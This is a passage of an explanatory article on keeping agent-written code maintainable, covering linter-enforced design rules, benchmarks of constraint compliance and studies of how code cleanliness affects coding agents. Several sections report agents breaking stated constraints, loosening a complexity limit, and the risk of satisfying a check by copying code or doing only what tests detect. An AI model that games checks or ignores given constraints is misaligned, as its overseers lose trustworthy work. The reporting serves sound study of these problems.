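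A second agent can write the tests instead, but only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's interpretation from its code, explanations or tests. Even then, two agents running the same model may make the same assumption. Writing the tests from the specification is better, though *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that this improved fault detection but didn't make it reliable.

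Checking the program against something outside the project is more dependable. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) examined a program that sends payments through the company Finix. The project included its own imitation of Finix, written by the same developer with the same model. Both the program and the imitation were written as if Finix's reply to a repeated payment request would contain a certain field. A single experiment in Finix's real test environment showed that it doesn't. The earlier checks could not reveal this mistake because they had all run against the imitation, which shared it.

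For the refund rule, the outside source is the shop's owner, who can decide cases such as the lamp without reading any code.

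## Can design constraints be enforced without human review, and do agents keep to them?

The shop's owner can decide what happens to the lamp on day 30, but probably has no opinion on where the refund rule belongs in the program. Programmers care because its location affects how easily they can change the program later. A reviewer used to notice when a change put code in the wrong place. A team that has stopped reading code has to write such preferences down as design constraints and check them another way.

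| Design constraint for the shop | What it takes to check it |
|---|---|
| Code that talks to the payment company must not use the refund rules | A list of which files import which |
| No file may exceed 400 lines | A line count |
| Only the logging module may print messages | A search for the forbidden call |
| Programs written for the old refund module must still work | A test that runs one of them |
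| New code should reuse the shop's date functions where they fit | Knowing those functions and judging whether they fit |
| Of several correct solutions, choose the one that suits the project | Knowing the project's history and plans |

Static analysis can check imports, file lengths and forbidden calls, and tests can check that old programs still work. But a person or a model has to judge whether an existing function fits, or which solution suits the project.

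### One rule, from violation to repair

Böckeler rebuilt an internal dashboard with agents to find out how far automatic checks could keep its code maintainable. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, she calls these checks sensors, because they give the agent feedback it can use to correct its work before a person looks at it. About halfway through the project, she and the agent divided the code into layers. "Routes" receive requests from the web page and pass them to "services". Services fetch data through "clients", which talk to outside systems, and use separate "domain" code for calculations. The tool dependency-cruiser checks which files import which, and one of her rules bans clients from importing services.

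The online shop could use the same rule. In dependency-cruiser's notation, it looks like this:

```javascript
{
  name: "clients-no-services",
  severity: "error",
  from: { path: "^server/clients/" },
  to: { path: "^server/services/" }
}
```

Suppose the shop asks an agent to stop late refunds, and the agent edits the client that sends money back through the payment company:

```typescript
// server/clients/payments.ts
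import { refundAllowed } from "../services/refunds";

export function sendRefund(order, asked) {
  if (!refundAllowed(order.bought, asked)) return "refused";
  return paymentCompany.refund(order.paymentId, order.price);
}
```

This works, but the import breaks the rule, so the next check fails with a message such as:

```text
error clients-no-services:
  server/clients/payments.ts → server/services/refunds.ts
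  Clients only exchange data with outside companies.
  Make the decision in a service, then call the client.
```

Böckeler added explanations like the last two lines to her own error messages, so that the agent would learn how to repair the code as well as what was wrong with it. Here the agent moves the decision into the service and leaves the client with nothing to do but send the money:

```typescript
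// server/services/refunds.ts
import { sendRefund } from "../clients/payments";

export function requestRefund(order, asked) {
  if (!refundAllowed(order.bought, asked)) return "refused";
  return sendRefund(order.paymentId, order.price);
}
```

The call centre can now use the same client to send an unhappy customer a goodwill refund on day 45, which the earlier version would have blocked.

Böckeler's agent broke her rules a handful of times, then used the tool's messages to correct itself. The rules also helped it tidy up folders that had become disorganized. But the shop's agent could have satisfied this rule by copying `refundAllowed` into the client, leaving two versions of the refund logic that could later differ. Dependency-cruiser works only with imports, file names and folders, so it would not detect the copy. Böckeler also had to add a rule that every new file must go into one of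 the planned folders, because the agent could otherwise create a folder that no rule covered.

Simple limits on length and complexity caught many of the agent's typical faults, though she had to switch them on herself. She let the agent suppress some warnings if it gave a reason, or raise a limit slightly where simplifying the code made no sense. The agent often raised the complexity limit, and she later found that this was the only limit she had written no guidance for. The length limits also led the agent to split parts of the web page into smaller and smaller pieces. Each piece met the limit, but the pieces had to pass long lists of values to each other, and the page as a whole became more tangled.

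Böckeler used a model to look for problems that involve many files. Claude Opus 4.7 gave poor advice when it had only the counts of imports and calls between files. For example, it flagged as a problem a component that she had introduced on purpose to connect the others. A review in which the model read the code itself, following detailed instructions by Vlad Khononov, was much better. It found three nearly identical copies of the code that receives requests. It also found login code in the component meant only to connect the others, where a programmer adding a new route could easily miss it. Böckeler had already noticed that a change to how users pick a date range touched more than 40 files, and the review showed why. None of her automatic rules had prevented these problems. A second run of the review found a problem that the first had missed, so one clean report from a model doesn't prove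 that the structure is sound.

### A million lines and none by hand

A team at OpenAI relied on such rules for a much larger program. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all the code, tests, documentation and tools. The engineers' main job became building a harness, which is the set of tools, rules, tests and feedback that surrounds a coding agent.

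The team started with an empty project in late August 2025. Over the next five months, it grew from three engineers to seven, who described tasks while Codex opened about 1,500 pull requests. The result was about a million lines of code, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but nobody built a handwritten version for comparison.

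Each area of the product, such as its settings, has six layers: types, config, repo, service, runtime and UI. They run from data definitions to screens, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Features that every area needs, such as login, must come in through a single interface called Providers. Codex wrote the linters (programs that check source code for broken rules) and structural tests that enforce these constraints. Other linters limit file size, enforce some naming conventions and require log messages in a standard format. As in Böckeler's project, the linters' error messages include instructions for fixing the problem.

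Within these boundaries, the team left Codex a lot of freedom. For instance, the program must check the form of any data that arrives from outside, but Codex chose the library for doing so. The team had first put all its guidance into one long instruction file. The file went out of date and left the agent less room for the task, so they cut it to about 100 lines that point to other documents. When a rule in the documentation was not enough, they turned it into an automatic check.

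The checks did not stop the code from getting worse. Codex copied the project's existing patterns, including bad ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop", but could not keep up. The team then wrote down principles, such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones. Codex now runs regular background tasks that look for departures from these principles, grade each part of the product and propose small repairs.

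The experiment shows that a team can build a large working product without writing code by hand, but not that it can do so without reading any. Lopopolo writes that people "may review pull requests, but aren't required to", and that the team has moved almost all review to agents. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it and keeps revising until the reviewing agents are satisfied. He doesn't say how many changes a person also read. People clearly read some of the code, because they cleaned it up on Fridays and their review comments became new rules. He also says that most of the clean-up proposals take less than a minute to review.

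Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, pointed out that everything OpenAI described was meant to keep the code maintainable, and that OpenAI didn't explain how the team verified what the software does. This is a little harsh, because Lopopolo describes Codex starting a separate copy of the product for each change, operating it in a browser, and recording videos of a bug before and after the repair. But he doesn't report how many defects there were or how often bad structure got past the checks. Böckeler also noted that OpenAI has an interest in convincing people that AI can maintain code. Lopopolo admits that the team doesn't know how well the product's structure will hold up over several years.

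The software engineer Addy Osmani generalizes this way of working in *Agentic Code Quality* (2026). He argues that agents produce too much code for anyone to read, so software quality now depends on the constraints around them. These include tests, security scans and performance limits as well as rules about structure. An agent may propose anything, but the constraints determine what reaches users. If agents produce changes faster than the checks can handle, a team can add checking capacity, slow the agents down or lower its standards. Osmani thinks people should step in when an automatic check fails.

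Osmani still reads and reviews code himself, and he chooses carefully where to rely on constraints alone. He notes that Guillermo Rauch's list of situations in which a programmer might be able to skip reading the code contains only low-stakes ones, such as a prototype that nobody uses. His advice to involve people when a check fails assumes that somebody has written the check, but in many projects the constraints that matter exist only in old discussions.

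### Rules that nobody wrote down

Django, a web framework, once had a bug that produced duplicate results from a database. The maintainers accepted a patch that added a call to `distinct()`, which removes repeated rows, because the patch passed all the tests. They reversed it after finding that `distinct()` did not handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL. The bug stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose `Exists()` instead.

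In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this bug to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro. The agent also added `distinct()`, and its change passed every test in a widely used benchmark.

A missing test is part of the problem in this example, since a suite that ran on PostgreSQL might well have exposed the fault. Yu and colleagues agree that more tests would help, but they argue that tests can't easily capture many of the things reviewers care about, such as reusing existing code or balancing speed against simplicity. In another of their examples, reviewers wanted a file-locking function to handle only the error that occurs when another program already holds the lock. The agent's patch handled every operating-system error the same way, so a more serious fault could look like a busy file.

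A benchmark called SWE-Shield measures how often this happens. Language models were used to turn reviewers' suggestions from review discussions in six open-source projects into design constraints, each with a note on when it applies. People then checked which constraints were relevant to each issue (a report of a bug or a missing feature), leaving 1,787 constraints for 495 issues. The agents had to resolve the issues without seeing the constraints.

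A majority vote of three models determined whether each patch complied with a constraint, violated it, or was one to which the constraint did not apply. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 318 patches and agreed with the vote 80.8% of the time, so the results below are approximate.

Depending on the agent, 36% to 43% of patches violated at least one constraint that applied to them. Yu and colleagues emphasise that fewer than half of the patches that passed the tests also satisfied all their constraints, but their detailed results range from 35% to 53%, so one of the seven agents did slightly better than half. These percentages also understate how well the agents did, because they count a patch as a failure if no constraint applied to it, which was the case for 13% to 24% of all patches. Among patches with at least one applicable constraint, whether or not they passed the tests,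 43% to 57% satisfied every constraint that applied.

Passing the tests was almost no guide to compliance. Yu and colleagues measured the connection with Cramér's V, a number between 0 and 1. At 0, knowing whether a patch passed doesn't help to predict whether it complied, and at 1 it predicts this perfectly. Here is an invented example with 200 patches:

| | Complied | Did not comply |
|---|---|---|
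| Passed the tests | 55 | 45 |
| Failed the tests | 45 | 55 |

For a table with two rows and two columns, V is the difference between the two diagonal products, divided by the square root of the product of all the row and column totals:

V = (55 × 55 − 45 × 45) ÷ √(100 × 100 × 100 × 100) = 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1

The highest value among the seven agents was 0.116, and no result was statistically significant. A team that accepts every patch that passes such tests therefore does almost nothing to filter out violations of these constraints.

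The agents violated constraints partly because they did not know them. When Yu and colleagues supplied the relevant constraints and asked the agents to revise their patches, the share of patches with a violation fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share stayed above 30% for every model, and all but GPT-5 passed fewer tests after the revision.

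These are 2025 models, and today's agents would probably do better. It is also unclear how people would score. Yu and colleagues found that some patches maintainers had accepted also broke constraints, but they do not report how many.

### When the agent knows the rule

In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned each constraint into a test, so they didn't need a model judge. They took requirements from real code reviews and looked for other projects where they would also make sense. They then planted a bug there and wrote a functional test for the repair and a constraint test for the requirement. They made 303 tasks in 75 Python projects this way, with a lot of help from models.

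In one task, a program exports tables to a format used by statisticians, but silently accepts data types that the format can't hold. The functional test checks that the program stops with an error when given such data. The constraint test checks that the error message names the unsupported type, so that the user knows what to fix. A repair that makes the program stop with an empty error message passes the functional test but fails the constraint test. Every task has one reference repair that passes only the functional test and another that passes both, which proves that the constraint is a separate requirement and that an agent can meet it.

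GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the four models they tried. It attempted each task once with the constraint in its instructions and once without:

| GPT-5.5, 303 tasks | Constraint withheld | Constraint supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the functional test | 229 | 227 |
| Passed both tests | 125 | 160 |
| Passed the functional test but broke the constraint | 104 | 67 |

It clearly helped to tell the agent about the constraint, but 67 of its 227 working repairs still broke it. Across all four models, 221 of 644 working repairs did. The other three models' pass rates on functional tests also fell by 3 to 10 percentage points when they were given a constraint.

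The agents had the most trouble with constraints that required them to look beyond the reported failure. GPT-5.5's working repairs met 63% of constraints that called for a more general fix, but 82% of those about telling a missing value from an empty one. He and colleagues chose constraints that a natural-looking repair could break, so violations are probably less common in everyday work.

Each constraint was also a test, so a team that ran the tests would have stopped all 67 of GPT-5.5's violations without reading any code. The agents in this experiment could not see the test results and try again. In the Microsoft experiment with the data table, agents that could do this passed nearly everything, although some neglected the library. If agents could see the constraint test results, they might repair most violations, but they might also do only what the tests can detect.

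Real instructions usually contain several constraints. A developer might ask an agent to edit only one folder, reproduce a bug before repairing it, and add a test. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 358 tasks with an average of eight constraints each. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, using a tool called Cline. It completed 43.6% of the tasks and met 70.1% of the individual constraints, but met every item on the checklist for a task only 19.0% of the time.

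The rate of full compliance is low mostly because an agent must meet all eight constraints in the same task. If it meets each one 70% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all eight in about 0.7⁸, or 6%, of tasks. Opus complied fully in 19% of tasks because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Full compliance is also low because, when two constraints conflict, an agent that correctly sacrifices the one the instructions rank lower still fails to comply in full.

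About 58% of ANCHOR's constraints concern tool use, the order of work, testing and reporting rather than design. Agents did worst on reporting, where the 14 main combinations of model and tool met 41% of constraints on average. They did better on constraints about dependencies (72%) and about how much of the code they could change (67%), which are also among the easiest for a program to check. Zhu and colleagues used fixed rules to check things like which files the agent had edited, and a model judge where rules weren't enough. The model judge agreed with the majority of five engineers on 89.4% of a sample of 480 items. When it disagreed, it had often accepted work that met only part of a constraint.

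### Would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to test whether a change is good enough for an open-source project's maintainers to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For each one, the maintainer lists criteria and marks some as blockers, which would stop a merge. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero. Any other solution earns points for each criterion it meets, with some criteria worth more than others.

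Programs check as much as possible, including whether the change touches files it shouldn't. They also run the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where the tests should fail. A model judge assesses what these checks can't, such as readability and whether the solution follows the project's usual patterns. A model also adapts some of the reference tests when an agent names its functions differently, so that a good solution doesn't fail because of its names.

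The October version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means doing what a sensible programmer would infer from the request and the existing code. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug in one place should also fix the same bug in a similar place nearby. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and the next best, Grok 4.7, 28.6%. The comparison leaves out Claude Fable 5.2 because it came about two weeks before Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

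These scores don't measure the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A score of 45.5% could mean that half of the solutions cleared the blockers and earned 91% of the points, or that 57% cleared them and earned 80%.

The benchmark's standard is also higher than the one the projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project accepted, partly because closer checking for the benchmark found cases that the original had missed. Cognition gives no score for human programmers, who might not do very well either.

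One of the tasks in the first version shows what a maintainer can object to in code that works perfectly. The agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may depend on them.\n";
```

Only the first line goes through the new function. The second goes straight to `std::cerr`, the channel for error messages, where `LOG_WARNING()` currently sends its text too. The user sees the same warning either way, so no test of the program's present behaviour can detect the problem. But if somebody later changes the function to save warnings in a file, the file will contain only the first line of each. The maintainer made this a blocker.

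A project could prevent the mistake by banning `std::cerr` everywhere except in the file that defines its logging functions. A simple search would then find every violation, and the agent could fix them without help. But someone had to notice the problem in the code before anyone could write that rule.

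## Does readable code still matter when the reader is an agent?

The maintainer who objected to the half-finished `LOG_WARNING()` change was thinking of whoever works on the warnings next. That is now likely to be an agent, and people disagree about how much the state of the code matters to agents.

Some think readability mattered only because of human limits. People forget what a variable held forty lines ago and get lost in nested conditions. A model can take in thousands of lines at once, so tidying code for it would be as pointless as tidying it for a compiler. If this view is right, a team that has stopped reading its code can stop cleaning it too.

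Others point out that agents have limits too. A model can process only so much text at a time, and its user usually pays for each token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes. An agent also rarely reads a whole program. It searches for a word, opens the files that contain it and reads on from there, so clear names and a sensible layout should help it much as they help a new colleague.

### The same program, clean and messy

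Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested this by giving an agent the same task in a cleaner and a messier version of the same program. They counted code as messier the more SonarQube rules it broke. SonarQube is a static analysis tool sold by SonarSource, where both of them work.

They built six pairs of programs, each with a clean and a messy version of the same project. Agents made three of SonarSource's own projects messier by merging small functions into large ones, copying logic and adding code that never runs. Other agents cleaned up three public projects. Each project's tests had to keep passing, so both versions in a pair did the same thing. In one pair, the clean version broke SonarQube's rules 94 times and the messy one 2,825 times.

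The 33 tasks described what the program should do but named no files or functions, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. One task, in a program called Genie that launches computing jobs, was to label each failed launch with the stage at which it failed. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times in each version, for a total of 660 trials. Hidden tests checked the results.

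| Measure | Cleaner code compared with messier code |
|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | 91.3% against 92.1% |
| Input tokens | 7.1% fewer |
| Output tokens | 8.5% fewer |
| Returns to files already edited | 34% fewer |
| Different files read | 3.2% more |

The agent did the work equally well in both versions, but it read and wrote a little less in the clean one. It also returned less often to files it had already changed, which Trivedi and Schmitt take as a sign that it was less uncertain about its edits.

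The drop in returns is the most reliable result, because it appeared in all six pairs. The reduction in tokens is less certain. When the agent attempted the same task ten times on the same code, the highest input token count was typically 2.5 times the lowest. Individual tasks ranged from 47% fewer input tokens on the cleaner code to 44% more, and 11 of 27 used more. Six further tasks served as a control, because they involved only code that was the same in both versions. Input tokens still differed by 3.8%, with fewer used in the messy version. The 7.1% reduction is not much larger than that, and the study gives no margin of error.

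The tasks also led the agent through the places where the two versions differed most, so everyday work would probably show a smaller effect. The hidden tests covered only the new behaviour, so the pass rates would not show whether the agent broke other things more often in the messy code.

### Why splitting a large function helped once and not again

The biggest saving that Trivedi and Schmitt describe in detail came from BCEL, a library for working with compiled Java programs. The agent had to add a note to each instruction in a printed listing. In the messy version, two functions, each several hundred lines long, handled every kind of instruction. In the clean version, two short functions each passed the work to about ten named helpers. The agent used 35% fewer input tokens and edited 31% fewer lines in the clean version.

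The files themselves were no shorter. The agent saved tokens because it could search for the right helper and read only that. The online shop's code could have the same problem:

```python
# One long function
def handle(request):
    if request.kind == "order":
        ...  # 90 lines
    elif request.kind == "refund":
        ...  # 120 lines, with postage somewhere in the middle

# Split by task
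def handle(request):
    if request.kind == "order":
        return place_order(request)
    elif request.kind == "refund":
        return refund_items(request) + refund_postage(request)
```

An agent that has to change how the shop refunds postage can go straight to `refund_postage`. In the long function, the agent can also find the right line by searching for "postage", but it then has to read the other 119 lines to learn what else depends on that line.

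In Genie, the agent had to limit how many jobs could run on a group of computers. The cleanup had moved some surrounding code into helpers but left the central launch logic unchanged. The agent still had to read that logic and more small functions around it, and used 8% more input tokens than in the messy version. Trivedi and Schmitt warn that a difference of about 10% on one task may be noise, so this case shows at most that the split brought no benefit.

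The wider results fit that explanation. The clean version took 1.8% more input tokens on the 13 tasks centred on one complicated piece of code, but 10.7% fewer on the 14 tasks that crossed several modules, where the agent also returned to edited files half as often. Ousterhout's objection that very short functions leave too many interfaces to learn seems to hold for agents too. Splitting a function helps if the new names let the agent skip most of the code.

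### A health score for code

CodeScene, another company that sells tools for measuring code quality, gives each file a CodeHealth score from 1 to 10. The score falls as its tool finds more or worse "code smells", which are patterns that make code hard for people to follow, such as deeply nested conditions, functions with many separate paths, and duplicated logic. Files that score 9 or more count as healthy. In CodeScene's earlier studies, low-scoring files contained more defects and took people longer to change.

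Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, asked whether the score also predicts how well models change code. They collected 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests, half of them healthy, and told models to refactor them, which means improving their structure without changing what they do. They counted a program as broken if it then failed any of its contest's tests.

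| Model | Broke healthy code | Broke unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| GLM-4 | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

The gap is clear for the five medium-sized models at the top of the table. In the last two rows it could be due to chance, partly because Borg and colleagues used only 1,000 programs there to save money. Claude Code also mostly changed names and formatting, which rarely breaks anything.

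The score is a weak guide to any single file. Borg and colleagues combined it with the file's length and a measure of the model's confidence, and their predictions of which programs would break were only slightly better than chance. Contest programs are also unusual, since people write them in a hurry and seldom maintain them.

In *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation*, Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model write unit tests for nearly 25,000 contest programs in Python, Java and C++. For Java, the median mutation score rose from 35% for the least healthy programs to 95% for the healthiest. But mutation scores varied widely among similarly healthy programs, so the correlation between code health and mutation score was only 0.21. For C++ it was 0.34. The correlation between code health and coverage never exceeded 0.15. The least healthy Java programs also took 45% more tokens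 to read than the healthiest, although they had only 9% more lines.

The study closest to professional work, *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026), is about code review. The researchers publicly registered their hypothesis and method before looking at any results, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. They took 465 pull requests that agents had written for 246 open-source projects. Four agents reviewed each pull request for security, performance, design and logic problems, and a fifth fixed them. The researchers repeated this with three models.

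For changes of the same size, each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 6.1% fewer tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 4.8% fewer for Qwen3.6 and 3.5% fewer for Claude Sonnet 5. A typical unhealthy pull request scored 2.8 and a typical healthy one 9.7, a difference of 6.9 points. For Sonnet 5 this gives 0.965^6.9 ≈ 0.78, so reviewing and repairing the healthy one would take about 22% fewer tokens. The reviewers read more when the code was unhealthy but made no more comments.

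However, the unhealthy files were also far longer, with a median of 2,146 lines against 128. Once Gullstrand Heander and colleagues controlled for file length, the score no longer predicted token use for any of the three models. Their agents could read at most 500 lines at a time, so a unhealthy file of median length takes five requests to read and a healthy one takes one. The researchers argue that length is one way bad design increases token use, because a well-designed program rarely keeps 2,000 lines in one file. That is reasonable, but it also means that a team shouldn't expect to save tokens by raising a file's score without shortening it. A simple limit on file length might bring much of the same saving.

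### Which rules help an agent?

Dave Thomas, a co-author of *The Pragmatic Programmer* (and not the founder of OTI whose definition Martin quoted), wondered why he was still tidying code for himself when Claude did most of the work on it. In *Clean Code is Good For AIs, Too*, he describes asking Claude which rules would suit a model instead. Claude designed a series of trials in which separate agents did the same task on code written in different styles, and both he and Claude graded the results. Thomas half expected something unreadable. After two days he had this list:

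- Give variables and functions long, descriptive names.
- Use no more than five local variables in one place.
- Keep functions to about four lines.
- Keep modules to about 700 lines, each with one purpose.
- Remove dependencies between parts of the program.
- Write good comments, which Thomas himself had argued against for decades.

His explanation, which he says he hasn't tested, is that people and models both have limited attention. Thomas believes the rules came from the trials and not from books. But the article doesn't report any scores or how many trials there were, and Claude both designed and graded the trials. Claude's training data also surely contained a lot of similar advice, so it might have produced the same list without any trials. Controlled studies support some of these rules much better than others.

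SonarSource and CodeScene have an interest in finding that code quality matters to agents, although both published inconvenient results, such as the equal pass rates and the effect of file length. Two other groups, mostly at universities, changed how programs looked without changing what they did, to test whether agents understand code or merely recognise it.

Of the things that make code readable, names have the strongest evidence of mattering to agents. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 500 real bugs from well-known Python projects and replaced the projects' names throughout, so that `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`. The share of bugs solved fell by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points across three models, which used between two and just over three times as many input tokens. On one Django bug, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the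 same repair. Changing the order of functions, or rewriting the code around the bug, lowered the share solved by at most 3.4 points.

That comparison slightly overstates the importance of names, because the researchers changed them everywhere but made the other changes only near the bug. The models had also seen projects like Django many times in training, so the new names took away familiarity as well as meaning. On 110 tasks newer than the model, GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% both with and without all the changes, though it used 22% more input tokens with them. This result is probably the better guide to a company's private code, which no model has memorised.

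Good names matter most for working out what code is for. Trivedi and Schmitt cite *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o's accuracy at summarising classes fell from 87.3% to 58.7% when the names carried no information. Its accuracy at predicting what the code would do when run fell less. This makes sense, because a function that subtracts two dates and compares the result with 30 could be about refunds or library loans, and a reader can tell which only from the names.

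Comments help if they are correct. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, gave weaker models the comments that stronger models had written while solving programming problems. Comments from correct solutions raised the weaker models' success rate by 17.2% on average, and comments from a different problem lowered it by 20.8%. These comments contained much of the solution, so they are more useful than most. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) also found a benefit, which was largest for models trained on code with comments. But *Inside Out* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which wrong comments did serious harm, missing comments did little harm, and removing all comments improved most models' results on one task.

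Trivedi and Schmitt checked whether comments explained their result. In one pair, the clean version had 8,205 more lines of comments than the messy one, and the agent used 1.2% more tokens on it. After they removed redundant comments and evened out the rest, the agent used 18% fewer tokens on the clean version. Part of that difference came from shorter files, and they ran only five trials per task. Still, the result suggests that comments that repeat the code make agents use more tokens. A team that wants comments for its agents should therefore keep the ones that explain something unusual and delete those that are out of date.

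The evidence on structure is more mixed. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, added unused code, double negatives and awkward conditions to about 7% of a project's lines, and renamed some local variables. They tested four models, each with two tools, on 54 tasks from two benchmarks. Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, tool and benchmark, but only six drops were statistically clear, and the largest was 6.7 points. The cost of successful runs rose by up to 22.9%. In one failure, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the bug report and found it in several lines of planted code that did nothing. Real programs seldom contain deliberate decoys, but an abandoned copy of an old function could mislead a search in the same way.

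None of these studies supports a limit of four lines per function, but the BCEL case and the review study suggest that very long, complicated functions are expensive. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues found that complicated functions and conditions were associated with higher repair costs for all three models. They had predicted the same for duplicated logic but found no clear effect. The cost of long files indirectly supports keeping modules small. The nearest thing to evidence for removing dependencies is the saving on tasks that crossed several modules, but the clean and messy versions differed in many other ways too.

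These factors probably leave a lot unexplained. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that differences between projects account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take to resolve. Projects differ more in how long they take to resolve agents' requests than people's, and none of the characteristics the study measured explained these differences.

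### How large is the benefit, and do stronger models need it less?

For a single task, clean code mostly just saves a modest amount of money. Trivedi and Schmitt's 7.1% is the best estimate for a whole program, but it excludes the tokens their agents used for cleaning. If a cleanup uses as many tokens as one ordinary task, it takes about 14 more tasks in the same code to recover them (1 ÷ 0.071). That makes cleanup worthwhile for code that agents change every week, but not for code they rarely touch. The result would be different if disorder built up from one change to the next, and the calculation leaves out the benefit to any people who need to understand the code.

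So readability does make a difference to agents, but the difference is uneven and much smaller than Martin's argument about human readers would suggest. A team that wants most of the benefit for little effort should start with accurate names and shorter files.

It is harder to say whether stronger models need clean code less. In the refactoring study, the gap in breakage rates between healthy and unhealthy code shrank from 8.6 percentage points for Qwen to 2.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.4 for Claude Code, mainly because the better systems broke less code of either kind. Claude Code still broke healthy programs 27% less often than unhealthy ones, close to Qwen's 31%, but it broke so few programs that its figure could easily be due to chance.

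Other results don't show a steady decline either. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest single drop in Mahmud and colleagues' experiment, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. In the review study, Sonnet 5 showed the weakest link between CodeHealth and cost, though it had shown the strongest in a small earlier trial. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues did not test the largest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and leave open whether the link holds for them. Messy code may rarely cause such models to fail, but they will still use more tokens on a file of 2,000 lines than on one of 100, unless they get better at skipping irrelevant lines.

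## Does agent-written code hold up as more is built on it?

Messy code makes a single task only slightly more expensive for an agent, but the cost could grow if each change leaves the code a little harder to extend. A change that passes its tests says little about this. Suppose the online shop wants a refund limit of 30 days and a notice that shows customers how many days they have left. Two agents write it like this:

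```python
# Agent 1
def refund_allowed(days):
    return days <= 30

def days_left(days):
    return 30 - days

# Agent 2
REFUND_DAYS = 30

def refund_allowed(days):
    return days <= REFUND_DAYS

def days_left(days):
    return REFUND_DAYS - days
```

Both versions behave identically, so any test gives the same result for both. Then the shop extends the limit to 60 days. Agent 2's code needs one edit, but in agent 1's code someone has to change the number in two places. If they miss the one in the notice, a customer on day 40 can still get a refund, but the notice shows −10 days left.

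Researchers can measure this kind of difference by having an agent build on the earlier code and then testing the result.

### The same task on human code and on agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did this with a method they call CodeThread. It starts from a real bug report or feature request and the project's code as it stood at the time:

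1. The researchers empty the functions involved, leaving only their names and parameters.
2. An agent writes the functions again from a description. Its version has to pass the tests that the original passed, without already solving the later request.
3. The same agent then works on the real request twice, once starting from the developers' functions and once from its own. The project's tests decide whether it succeeded.

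The 1,377 tasks came from 78 projects in ten programming languages. Four models took part, all of them now old. The main comparison uses the 406 tasks on which all four got past the second step. Adding up the results for each type of task gives these totals:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 (53%) | 191 (47%) |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46%) | 187 (46%) |
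| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52%) | 173 (43%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53%) | 192 (47%) |

The agents' average success rate was 5.5 percentage points lower when they built on agent code. The largest drop on any one benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on a set of longer tasks that touch several files. GPT-5 dropped 12.5 points on another benchmark, but that was only two tasks out of 16, and overall it did equally well on both kinds of code. The average drop was largest for refactoring, at 8.2 points, and smallest for bug fixes, at 4.1. Each agent attempted each task only once per version, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to luck.

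Patel and colleagues examined the cases where an agent succeeded on only one of the two versions. In 64% of them, it succeeded on the human version. Neither the complexity of the code, measured in two ways, nor the length of the functions the agent had rewritten helped predict which version would work. The best predictor in the rewritten code was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors. Such a change multiplied the odds that only the human version would work by 1.83, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

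In the shop's code, a change like this could be a single line:

```python
# Developer: stops with an error if the purchase date is missing
bought = order["bought"]

# Agent: assumes the customer bought the item today
bought = order.get("bought", today)
```

If every order in the tests has a date, both versions pass. Later the shop asks for a list of orders with incomplete records, and an agent builds it by collecting the errors. This works with the developer's line, but with the agent's line the list is always empty, and the shop has meanwhile been giving refunds on every order without a date.

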